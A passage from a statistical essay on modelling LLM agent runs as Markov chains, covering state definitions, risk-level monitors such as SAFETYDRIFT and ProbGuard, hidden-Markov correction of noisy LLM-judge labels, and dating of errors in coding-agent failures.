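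Merging clean steps with steps in error is harder to detect. Suppose every working step is labeled "tool call", but the run actually follows the toy rates from the five runs, q = 0.16, r = 0.20 and b = 0.10. A run that starts clean cannot fail at the first step. If it is still going, its chance of failing is 1.6% at the second step, 3.0% at the fourth and eventually about 3.8%. The chance rises because the run is increasingly likely to be in error. A second-order chain hardly helps, because the last two labels are both "tool call" whether or not the run is in error. The timing test uses only successful runs, so it may miss the problem too.

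This is the main obstacle to reading q and r from TraceToChain's output. In the sales-file run, the agent loads a file at step 2 and again at step 6. The first load puts the run in error and the second takes it out of error, but both loads would probably be in the same cluster. A cluster of retries seems closer to an error state, but an agent may retry after a harmless network failure, or carry on with the wrong file and never retry. An analyst could split each cluster into a clean version and an in-error version, but that would require labels again.

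### State machines from real logs

Cho and colleagues tried a simpler construction on twelve public datasets, most of them logs of real agents. Their state is the last recorded action of the agent or environment, so a log with 24 kinds of action gives 25 states, including the start. This method needs no clustering, but someone still has to decide which actions count as the same kind.

Their results give some idea of how well a first-order chain would fit real runs. They measured uncertainty about the next action in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the uncertainty is 1.06 bits given the last action, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. Knowing two actions instead of one clearly lowers it. The drop is smaller in SWE-smith, another set of coding runs (0.63 to 0.55), and there is none in Mind2Web, a set of web tasks (0.74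 to 0.79).

We can roughly apply the Akaike criterion to the SWE-agent figures. With 24 kinds of action, a second-order chain has about 12,700 more parameters than a first-order one. A gain of 0.26 bits per action, or 0.18 in natural-log units, outweighs the criterion's penalty for those parameters after about 70,000 actions. The 2,000 runs contain about 110,000, so we would probably reject a first-order chain on these states under TraceToChain's own rule. On held-out runs, a model that used the last seven actions cut the uncertainty from 1.07 bits to 0.69.

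In the same data, the order of actions seems to reveal little about failure. Cho and colleagues fitted one chain to successful SWE-agent runs and another to failed ones, then scored new runs by which chain fitted better. Given one failed and one successful run picked at random, this score ranks them correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adding details of what happened in each state, such as error messages and the length of the agent's messages, raised the figure to 81%. On the customer service tasks of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, successful and failed runs made the same set of transitions and differed only in how often they made each one.

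A learned state need not match a visible action. *ATLAS* (2026) contrasts TraceToChain's explicit states with the hidden behavioral states it infers from the sequence of actions. Hidden states can retain some information about earlier steps, so they might separate the two kinds of tool call in the coding example, but they don't necessarily correspond to whether the agent is in error.

### States defined by hand

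Another option is to choose states for the question at hand. *Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes ProbGuard, which learns a chain over symbolic states and estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe one. For a household robot, a state might record whether there is a fork in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. People write these conditions, and ProbGuard estimates the probabilities from logs. Cho and colleagues ran ProbGuard on general agent logs. Nobody had written such conditions for these logs, so they had to use the last action as the state. ProbGuard ranked failed and successful runs correctly only 53% to 72% of the time, depending on the dataset.

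*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines all its states in advance. Twelve rules assign each step one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. For example, reading credentials raises the level, and sending them over the network is a violation. Each state has a definite meaning, while a cluster of similar steps may not.

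They don't guarantee the Markov property, though. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks. A first-order chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, a second-order chain 81.6% and a third-order chain 83.6%. A formal test rejected the first-order chain (p < 0.001), but the first-order chain was still as good as the second-order chain at warning of coming violations. Each caught 94.7% of violating runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the others.

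Pooling tasks distorted the estimates more. In the combined data, an agent at the mild level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. This was partly because mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states came from all kinds of task. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each type of task, the higher levels were riskier, as they should be. The mild level had combined two situations with very different risks. In communication tasks the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1%, and in system administration and debugging it was below 5%.

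The choice of end states also affects what a chain predicts. SAFETYDRIFT has an end state for a violation but none for a task completed safely, and its risk levels never fall. Its chain therefore predicts that every agent eventually commits a violation, even though only 4% of the system administration runs did. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that this prediction applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and they use the five-step probabilities instead.

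## LLM judges that mislabel steps: correction with a hidden Markov model

To estimate q and r, an analyst needs labels that separate clean steps from steps in error, and clustering doesn't provide them. Labeling logs by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model, called a judge. Judges mislabel some steps, and a modest number of wrong labels can change the estimated rates several-fold. The hidden Markov model, which biostatisticians use for faulty medical tests, treats the true state as unseen and each label as a noisy reading of it.

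### How often judges are wrong

Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models on TRAVERSE, asking each for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The best judge on software runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the exact step in 26.8% of the runs that contained a mistake. The best on terminal runs, GPT-5.5, did so in 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs in each domain.

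The judges were better at telling whether a run contained a mistake at all, but they erred in opposite directions. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean cases that it passes. The table gives both for whole runs, with the specificities calculated from the published precision, recall and run counts:

| Judge | Domain | Exact step found | Sensitivity | Specificity |
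|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | software | 22% | 82% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | software | 27% | 71% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | software | 7% | 32% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | terminal | 32% | 98% | about 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | terminal | 30% | 97% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the software runs that didn't have a mistake, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed two-thirds of the runs that did. Newer models may well do better.

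Each judge returned only one step number per run, so we can't calculate its accuracy on single steps from these results. We can make a rough estimate for GPT-5.5, which flagged 80% of the clean terminal runs. Those runs average 31 steps. If GPT-5.5 were equally likely to raise a false alarm at every step, independently of the others, its specificity per step would be 0.20^(1/31), or about 0.95, meaning that it would judge about 95% of clean steps correctly.

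Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to label every step. They rewarded it for the product of sensitivity and specificity rather than their average. Most steps are right, and a model that labeled all of them as right would have perfect specificity and zero sensitivity, so it would score 0.5 on the average but zero on the product.

### What the noise does to the rates

Take a long-running chain with only two states, clean and in error. The true rates are q = 0.02 and r = 0.20, so an error lasts five steps on average. After every step, a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 labels the state of the run. (The prompt has to ask about the state of the run, not whether the last step was right.)

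In the long run, 0.02/0.22 of the steps, or one in eleven, are in error. Among 22,000 pairs of consecutive steps, 20,000 therefore start clean and 2,000 start in error. The next table counts the pairs that the judge labels "clean" and then "in error", which an analyst would read as the start of an error:

| True states | Pairs | Chance of these two labels | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then clean | 19,600 | 0.95 × 0.05 | 931 |
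| Clean, then in error | 400 | 0.95 × 0.80 | 304 |
| In error, then clean | 400 | 0.20 × 0.05 | 4 |
| In error, then in error | 1,600 | 0.20 × 0.80 | 256 |
| Total | 22,000 | | 1,495 |

The judge labels the first step of a pair "clean" 19,400 times and "in error" 2,600 times. In 1,495 of the pairs that start "clean", it labels the second step "in error", so the apparent error rate is 1,495/19,400, or about 0.077, nearly four times the true rate. In a long run, the labels switch from "in error" to "clean" as often as they switch from "clean" to "in error", so the apparent recovery rate is 1,495/2,600 = 0.575. Errors seem to last 1.7 steps on average instead of five.

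Most of the distortion comes from false alarms during clean stretches. After a false alarm, the next label is "clean" about 94% of the time, so the false alarm looks like an error that the agent repaired immediately. A missed step in the middle of a real error causes similar distortion, because it looks like a recovery followed by a relapse. If the judge had perfect specificity and the same sensitivity, the apparent q would be only 0.028.

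The judge labels 11.8% of steps "in error", not far from the true 9.1%, so checking that a judge gets the overall share of errors about right is a poor test of whether its labels give the right rates. The labels also make agents look much better at repairing mistakes than they are. Overestimating recovery is more dangerous than underestimating it if someone uses the rates to decide how long an agent can work unsupervised.

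### From HIV markers to hidden states

Satten and Longini faced this problem with CD4 counts, a blood measurement that falls as HIV infection progresses, in *Markov Chains with Measurement Error* (1996). They divided the counts of 430 men in San Francisco into seven stages, with up to 17 measurements per man. Patients seemed to jump back and forth between stages because the counts fluctuate and the laboratory measures them imprecisely. They called a Markov chain fitted to the raw stages "too rough". Adding measurement error to the model gave a significantly better fit and a more plausible course of disease.

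In 2003, Jackson and colleagues applied a hidden Markov model to ultrasound screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, estimating misclassification and progression rates together. The msm software, which Jackson used for the heart transplant data, includes the same approach.

The model has two parts. The true states follow a Markov chain with the usual matrix K. A second matrix gives the probability of each label in each true state. Jackson calls it the misclassification matrix, and for the judge in the example it is:

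| True state | Labelled "clean" | Labelled "in error" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| In error | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An analyst can fix some entries in advance. For example, if an automatic test shows for certain that a run has failed, the failed state gets its own row, with a one for the label "failed" and zeros elsewhere.

### The likelihood of a four-step log

Suppose a run starts clean and the judge labels its first four steps clean, in error, in error, clean. An analyst who trusted the labels would count one error and one recovery. The hidden Markov model calculation covers all 16 possible sequences of true states. It multiplies each sequence's probability by the probability that the sequence would produce these labels, then adds up the products.

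For a run of 30 steps, there are more than a billion sequences, but a product of matrices gives the same sum:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}K D_1\,K D_2\cdots K D_n\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row vector on the left means that the run starts clean. Each D is a diagonal matrix of the observed label's probabilities in the two states, diag(0.95, 0.20) for the label "clean" and diag(0.05, 0.80) for "in error".

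Working through the product from left to right is known as the forward algorithm. It keeps two running totals, one for each state the run could now be in. At step 1, the run is clean with probability 0.98 and in error with probability 0.02. The label "clean" multiplies these by 0.95 and 0.20, which leaves 0.931 and 0.004. At step 2, the total for the error state is

$$(0.931\times0.02+0.004\times0.80)\times0.80\approx0.0175.$$

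Here are the totals for all four steps:

| Step | Label | Total for clean | Total for in error | Chance of being in error, given the labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.9310 | 0.0040 | 0.4% |
| 2 | in error | 0.0457 | 0.0175 | 28% |
| 3 | in error | 0.0024 | 0.0119 | 83% |
| 4 | clean | 0.0045 | 0.0019 | 30% |

The likelihood of the log is the sum of the last two totals, about 0.0064. The likelihood of a collection is the product of the likelihoods of its runs.

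One flagged step after a clean stretch is weak evidence of an error because errors are rare, but two flagged steps in a row are much stronger evidence. If the judge had flagged only step 2, the probability that the run was really in error at that step, given all the labels, would be 9%.

The outcome of the run can also improve the estimate of earlier states. Suppose a reliable test runs after step 4, and the run passes only if its final state is clean. Without the test, the chance that the run was in error at step 3 is 65%. It rises to more than 99% if the run fails the test and falls to 50% if it passes. To use the result, the analyst replaces the column of ones at the end of the product with a column that has a one for the known final state and a zero for the other.

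### Fitting the model and decoding the states

In practice, the analyst doesn't know q, r or the judge's error rates, so estimates them by maximizing the likelihood. Jackson describes two ways to do this. The msm package evaluates the matrix product and maximizes it directly. Discrete-time applications, such as speech processing, usually use the Baum–Welch algorithm, a form of expectation–maximization (EM).

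The EM version works much like the counting in the five toy runs. It starts from a guess at all the rates and calculates from it the expected number of moves of each kind. With the rates above, the four-step log counts as 0.68 of an error and 0.38 of a recovery. The algorithm adds up these expected counts over all runs and divides them by the expected number of steps spent in each state to get new values of q and r. It updates the judge's sensitivity by dividing the expected number of error steps labelled "in error" by the expected number of error steps. It then repeats the procedure with the new values. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a local peak, so it is best to run it from several starting points.

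A discrete-time program is the natural choice for agent logs because the steps are evenly spaced. msm works in continuous time and would allow for state changes between one label and the next, as with the yearly angiograms. With one step as the unit of time, q = 0.02 and r = 0.20 correspond to transition intensities of about 0.023 and 0.226.

The fitted model can also estimate the true states of a particular run, which is called decoding. The Viterbi algorithm, which msm includes, finds the most likely sequence of states. For the four-step log, that sequence is never in error and has a probability of 32%. A sequence with an error at steps 2 and 3 followed by a recovery has 28%, and one with an error from step 2 onwards has 24%. Yet taking each step separately, the run was probably in error at step 2 (63%) and at step 3 (65%). The two results differ because the probability of an error is divided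 among several sequences.

Either answer may be good enough for choosing which runs to read. To estimate rates, an analyst should use the fitted values of q and r rather than count moves along the decoded sequence, which contains no errors in this example.

The numbers here are invented. The recent work on LLM judges discussed below corrects a proportion, such as a success rate, and doesn't estimate transition rates.

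### When labels alone are enough

It may seem impossible to learn a judge's error rates without knowing any true states, but disagreements between judges contain some of this information. Suppose three judges label the same cases and, once the true state is given, their mistakes are independent. Any correlation between their labels must then come from the true state. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the formulas. Let θ be the share of cases in error and J a judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, a measure known as Youden's J. The covariance between two judges' labels is

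$$c_{jk}=\theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k.$$

The third central moment, which is the average product of all three judges' deviations from their means, is

$$T=\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3.$$

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

If the ratio is 7.1, for example, θ is 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the sign of T. The covariances then give each judge's J, which can be combined with θ and the share of cases the judge flags to calculate its sensitivity and specificity. Two judges are not enough, because they provide only one covariance. Dawid and Skene published an EM method for estimating the error rates of several human observers in 1979.

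In a hidden Markov model, consecutive labels from one judge can take the place of labels from three judges, because the labels before, at and after a step are independent given the true state at that step. Allman, Matias and Rhodes used this independence in 2009 to prove that hidden Markov models are identifiable for almost all parameter values, meaning that unlimited data would determine the parameters. With two states and two possible labels, sequences of three labels are long enough for this.

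In the two-state example, the information about the true chain comes from how quickly the correlation between labels fades with distance. Labels one step apart have a correlation of 0.348. If the labels themselves formed a Markov chain, the correlation two steps apart would be 0.348², or 0.121, but it is 0.271. Noise weakens both correlations by the same factor, so the ratio of 0.271 to 0.348, which is 0.78, equals 1 − q − r for the true chain.

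There are exceptions. If J is zero, the labels are unrelated to the states. If q + r = 1, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so consecutive labels are independent and can only be used to estimate how often the judge flags a step.

The names of the states can also be swapped without changing the long-run pattern of labels. A chain with q = 0.20 and r = 0.02, labelled by a judge with sensitivity 0.05 and specificity 0.20, produces exactly the same pattern as the original example, but its "error" state is really the clean one. We can rule out this swap by requiring J to be positive, so that the judge flags error steps more often than clean ones, or by knowing that every run starts clean.

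A bigger worry is that the argument depends on the Markov assumption. If some tasks are much harder than others, even a perfect judge's labels will stay correlated over many steps, because a flagged step suggests a hard task. A hidden Markov model that doesn't account for difficulty could fit this pattern as a persistent hidden state seen through a noisy judge, and would then "correct" labels that were right. This is a real risk, because the human labels in TRAVERSE cluster in some runs. An analyst can't determine which explanation is true from the labels alone, but can with a hand-checked sample.

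### What a hand-checked sample adds

With true states for some of the steps, the analyst can estimate the judge's error rates directly. The oldest correction of this kind is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with newer methods. If p is the share of cases that the judge flags, the corrected share is

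$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

In the two-state example, this is (0.118 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75, or 0.091, which is correct. But the formula recovers only the share of steps in error, which is the same for a chain with q = 0.02 and r = 0.20 as for one with q = 0.05 and r = 0.50. To get the rates, the analyst needs to correct pairs or longer sequences of labels, as the hidden Markov model does. The analyst includes the hand-checked states in the same likelihood by setting the running total for the other state to zero at each checked step.

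The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose someone checks 200 random steps, of which about 18 are in error and 182 are clean. The specificity then has a standard error of about 0.016. Lowering the specificity by one standard error changes the corrected share from 0.091 to 0.071, and raising it by the same amount changes the share to 0.110. Because most steps are clean, even a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes many wrongly flagged steps.

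In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), Feng, Shen and colleagues test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels in one comparison. Every practical method they tried had less statistical power than a test that used the judge's true error rates, a loss they call the "Oracle Gap". Their variance formula explains this loss. For a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, and a failure rate of 25%, about 98% of the variance comes from the 100 human labels, so adding more judge labels would hardly help.

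When there are few human labels, limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range can help. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the human labels to calculate a 75% interval for each error rate, then maximize the likelihood only within these intervals. This introduces some bias but reduces the variance. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use a single pair of error rates for all cases. Estimating separate error rates for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest baseline. A hidden Markov model could use similar limits.

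Checking whole runs, or at least long stretches, is probably better for estimating transition rates than checking scattered single steps. Consecutive checked steps show real moves between states. They also show whether the judge's mistakes come one at a time or in streaks, which strongly affects the correction.

### When a judge repeats its mistakes

The hidden Markov model assumes that, given the true states, the judge's labeling mistakes are independent across steps. This is doubtful when the judge is a language model that reads the same task and much of the same log each time. If it misunderstands what the task requires, it may flag every step that follows.

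In an extreme case, the agent never makes a mistake, but the judge starts a streak of false alarms with probability 0.02 per step, and each streak ends with probability 0.20 per step. The labels then look exactly like those of a perfect judge watching an agent with q = 0.02 and r = 0.20, so no analysis of the labels alone could distinguish the two cases. Isolated false alarms make recovery look too fast, but streaks can make an agent appear to get stuck when it doesn't.

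There is good evidence that judges repeat their mistakes when asked the same question again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Each model judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same answer, given whether it was really right, was between 0.50 and 0.93. With a correlation of ρ, the number of independent judgments that N repeated ones are worth is

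$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

By this formula, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than two, because N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ.

Zhang and Martinez fitted a model that ignores the correlation, treating the ten judgments as independent, in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. It underestimated the judge's total error rate (the false-acceptance rate plus the false-rejection rate) in all 42, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% interval for the false-acceptance rate never contained the true value. A judge that is consistently wrong gives the same answer ten times, and under the independence assumption this agreement raises the judge's estimated accuracy.

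A version with one extra parameter for the correlation did much better. On the balanced set, its 95% intervals for the share of right answers and the false-acceptance rate contained the true value about 90% of the time. It needs at least five judgments per item, compared with three for the simpler model. When the judge hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (J below 0.2), even this model ranked them no better than chance.

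Human labels improved estimates of overall shares more than estimates for single items. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct labels for 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 0.122 to 0.027 in the settings where J was positive. The ranking of the remaining items did not improve. For agent logs, this suggests that hand-checking a modest sample may give decent estimates of the rates while leaving the state at any particular step uncertain. But the items were single answers, and mistakes on consecutive steps of a run may be correlated to a different degree.

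Using different models as judges may not solve the problem either. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. The judges' verdicts remained strongly dependent even among runs with the same true outcome and similar length, although two of the judges were built on the same model.

### When a judge's accuracy depends on the agent

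Comparing agents also requires assuming that the judge is equally accurate for all of them. In the analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, the three judges correctly labeled 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that produces long runs would still get an unfairly low score.

The bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful short runs and 50% of successful long runs, and fails 90% of unsuccessful runs of either length. An analyst measures the judge's accuracy on short runs only. One agent works in short runs and has a true success rate of 50%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers. Another works in long runs and succeeds 60% of the time. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of its runs, and the correction gives (0.34 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 30%, so the better agent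 appears far worse. Estimates of recovery rates can be biased in the same way if the judge misses a larger share of one agent's repairs.

Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote can make the labels less accurate. If the judge recognizes 30% of the successes in long runs, a vote of nine independent judgments would recognize only 10%. Voting improves accuracy only when each judgment is right more than half the time, and below that it pushes accuracy towards zero.

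One remedy is to let the judge's error rates vary with measured characteristics. Jackson's model can do this through a logistic regression, which could include the length of the run, the type of task or the agent. But estimating these effects takes many human labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the runs they wanted to evaluate were in groups with enough labels, compared with 80% with 4,800 labels.

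They recommend auditing a random sample of each agent's own runs instead. A model predicts the outcome of every run from the judge's verdict and other features. People then check runs chosen at random with known probabilities, and the differences between their findings and the predictions are used to correct the average prediction. This removes bias even if the predictions are poor, because the correction relies on the random selection of runs, not on assumptions about how the judge errs. In a partly synthetic comparison of four agents, correcting with one fixed pair of error rates gave a bias of up to 0.245 and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.003.

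Ameur and colleagues use audits to estimate success rates, but the idea extends to q and r. For q, the analyst can use audits to correct the average numbers of errors started and clean steps per run, then divide the first by the second. Chen and colleagues describe a simple version of this correction, called prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over the unaudited runs and subtracts its average mistake in the audited ones.

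As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are audited at random:

| Average per run | Judge, other 900 runs | Judge, audited runs | People, audited runs | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors started | 2.04 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Clean steps | 26.5 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 27.3 |

The judge's labels on the 900 runs give an error rate of 0.077. The corrected figures give 0.54/27.3, or about 0.020. The calculation assumes that the people who check the runs are right, but it doesn't require the runs to be Markov or the judge's mistakes to be independent.

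Correcting for the judge's mistakes makes the estimate less precise. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples, but neither method gains much from a poor judge's labels. In the example, most of the errors the judge reports are false alarms, so the corrected figure is probably less precise than one based on the 100 audited runs alone. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are this noisy. The audited runs contain only about 60 real errors, so q is uncertain by at least a quarter in either direction. A hidden Markov model can use the other 900 runs more fully, but only if its assumptions about the agent and the judge are close to true.

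## Coding-agent failures noticed late: dating the first error

A failing test shows that the run is in error now, but the mistake behind it may have happened twenty steps earlier. An analyst who dates the error to the test will get different values of q, r and b than one who dates it to the mistake, even if no state is mislabeled.

*Failure as a Process* measures this delay in 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks. The runs come from seven models released in 2025, each in three scaffolds, and 1,184 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people read each failed run in full and decided the labels. The two agreed closely on the dates (weighted kappa of at least 0.94), though both started from the same draft.

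### Three dates in a failed run

The annotators dated three events: the decisive error, lock-in, and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. The decisive error is the mistake that determines the failure. They identified it in hindsight, and it need not be the first mistake in the run. Lock-in is the point after which they saw no correct recovery.

| Event | Median step in failed runs |
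|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, a GPT-5 agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2, but the command silently failed. The agent took the lack of output for success and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The annotators put lock-in at step 6. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

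Subtracting one median from another can mislead. The medians for the decisive error and lock-in are five steps apart, but the median gap within a run is one step. In 39% of failed runs there is no gap, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The nine or ten steps between the error and its first sign are also a difference between medians. The median of 16 for the first sign covers only runs with a visible sign, so including the others would make the typical delay longer.

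The choice of date also affects the estimated fatality rate, b. Most failed runs continue for many steps after lock-in, so an analyst who dates the failed state from lock-in will get a much higher b than one who dates it from the end of the run.

Labels made while a run is in progress are also likely to be late. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a run and tested whether it could detect that the run had already locked in. The model detected 18% of locked-in cases when given only the task name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in.

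### The decisive step in Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Formally, a mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Taken literally, this definition would make the first mistake in almost any failed run decisive, even one that the agents later repaired. But the annotators were instructed in writing to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then that agent's first mistake.

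Wang and colleagues dated the errors again in 88 of these runs, as part of their study of 95 failures. They looked for the origin, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. A language model, Claude, made all the annotations, and there is no figure for how well people would agree with each other on the same task. In the 88 runs, the median origin is 0.18 of the way through the run. Compared with the human label, the origin is:

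| Position of the origin | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 37 |
| At the decisive step | 40 |
| After the decisive step | 11 |

When the origin comes before the human-labeled decisive step, the plan or the list of known facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. When the origin comes after that step, the label usually marks a real error that the agents repaired, and a later error caused the failure. Most of these 11 runs therefore contain a recovery that a single decisive-step label would not record.

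The median distance from the origin of the error to its symptom, meaning the wrong final answer or the end of the run, is 5.5 steps, or 0.67 of the run. Because of how the symptom is defined, this figure isn't comparable with the delay in *Failure as a Process*. Contradicting evidence often appears much sooner. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was present when the error was introduced. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. The "date of discovery" could therefore be when the evidence first appears, when an agent recognizes the problem (which ReInBench records), or when the result fails.

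### What a late date does to the rates

Suppose a scaffold runs the tests after steps 10, 20, 30 and so on. The agent makes an error at step 13, the test after step 20 fails, and the agent repairs the error at step 23. Here is what the run contributes to the counts, depending on how the analyst dates the error:

| | Error dated to step 13 | Error dated to step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that start clean | 13 | 20 |
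| Errors per clean step | 1/13 = 0.08 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Steps that start in error | 10 | 3 |
| Repairs per step in error | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Dating the first error late moves seven steps from the error state to the clean state, which makes the agent look less prone to error and much quicker to recover.

Errors that the agent makes and repairs between two tests don't appear in the test results. With the rates from the judge example, q = 0.02 and r = 0.20, about 817 of 1,000 ten-step intervals that start clean contain no error, 100 contain an error but end clean, and 83 end in error. If a perfect test every ten steps is the only information about the state, an analyst who dates each error to the test that finds it counts 83 errors in 10,000 steps and estimates q as 0.0083, less than half the true rate.

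The apparent r is also too low. Of the intervals that start in error, 83% end clean, which the analyst would read as 0.083 repairs per step, so errors would seem to last 12 steps instead of five. The direction of the bias in r therefore depends on how the records date errors and repairs. Recovery looks too fast when errors are discovered late but repairs are dated exactly, and it can look too slow when both are dated to the tests.

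### Likelihoods for errors between tests

Biostatisticians have standard methods for these problems. Studies of agent logs don't seem to have used them yet, so the numbers below are invented.

If errors persist until a test finds them, a run that passes at step 10 and fails at step 20 had its first error between those steps, so the onset is interval-censored. If S(t) is the probability of no error through step t, this run contributes S(10) − S(20) to the likelihood, and a run that passed its last test at step 30 contributes S(30). *Likelihood for interval-censored observations from multi-state models* (Commenges, 2003) gives the general form.

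If the error rate per step is a constant q, the probability that a run has no error through step t is S(t) = (1 − q)^t. Suppose 100 runs have tests at steps 10, 20 and 30. The first failed test comes at step 10 in 26 runs, at step 20 in 19 and at step 30 in 14, and 41 runs pass all three. Counting each run's tests up to and including its first failure gives 229 tests, of which 59 fail. The estimate of (1 − q)^10 is therefore 170/229, or 0.742, which makes q 0.029. Dating each first error to the test that caught it would give 59/2,290 = 0.026, and placing it in the middle of the interval before that test would give 0.029. In this simple case, the late dates change the estimate of q only slightly.

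Turnbull's estimator, published in 1976, does not assume a constant error rate. It is most useful when agents run their tests at different steps, so that the intervals overlap. Suppose two runs had their first error between steps 1 and 10, a third between steps 6 and 15, and a fourth between steps 11 and 20. The likelihood is highest when all the probability lies in steps 6–10, where three of the runs could have had their first error, and steps 11–15, where two could have.

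The algorithm starts by giving each range a probability of one half. The third run fits both ranges, so it counts as half a run in each, and steps 6–10 get 2.5 of the four runs, or 0.625. The algorithm then divides the third run in the new proportions and repeats the calculation until the probability for steps 6–10 settles at two-thirds. The data can't show where within steps 6–10 the errors fall.

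Errors that the agent can repair need a different likelihood, because a run may have left the clean state and returned between two passing tests. Jackson credits it to Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1985) and Kay (1986). For each pair of consecutive tests, the analyst takes the probability of moving from the first observed state to the second over the gap between them, then multiplies these probabilities together. In continuous time they come from the matrix exponential

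$$P(t)=\exp(tQ)=I+tQ+\frac{(tQ)^2}{2!}+\dots,$$

where Q holds the transition intensities and each of its rows sums to zero. The result covers every possible path between the two tests, including errors made and repaired on the way. For logs measured in steps, the matrix power K^t does the same job, and unequal gaps between tests just need different powers.

With two states, we can calculate the rates by hand. In the example, a clean run is in error at the next test with probability 0.083, and a run in error is clean at the next test with probability 0.833. Subtracting both from 1 gives (1 − q − r)^10, which is coincidentally also about 0.083. Its tenth root is 0.78, so q + r = 0.22. Splitting 0.22 in the ratio 0.083 to 0.833 gives q = 0.02 and r = 0.20.

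The correction makes the estimate less precise. Only about 100 of the 1,100 intervals start in error, so the figure of 0.833 has a standard error of 0.037. Moving it by one standard error changes r to 0.17 or 0.24. With tests every twenty steps, the remainder after subtraction would be 0.007, and the sampling error would be much larger than that. Lawless and Nazeri Rad (2015), in *Estimation and Assessment of Markov Multistate Models with Intermittent Observations on Individuals*, study the effect of the gap between observations numerically.

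As with the heart patients' check-ups, the likelihood also requires that the current state doesn't trigger the test. An agent that runs the tests because it has just noticed a bug breaks this condition.

Another problem is that the agent reads the test results. In *Failure as a Process*, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. The repair rate therefore probably rises after a failed test, so one constant r would mix two different rates. An analyst could use separate states for hidden and visible errors, or save a copy of the working folder every ten steps and test the copies afterwards without showing the agent the results.

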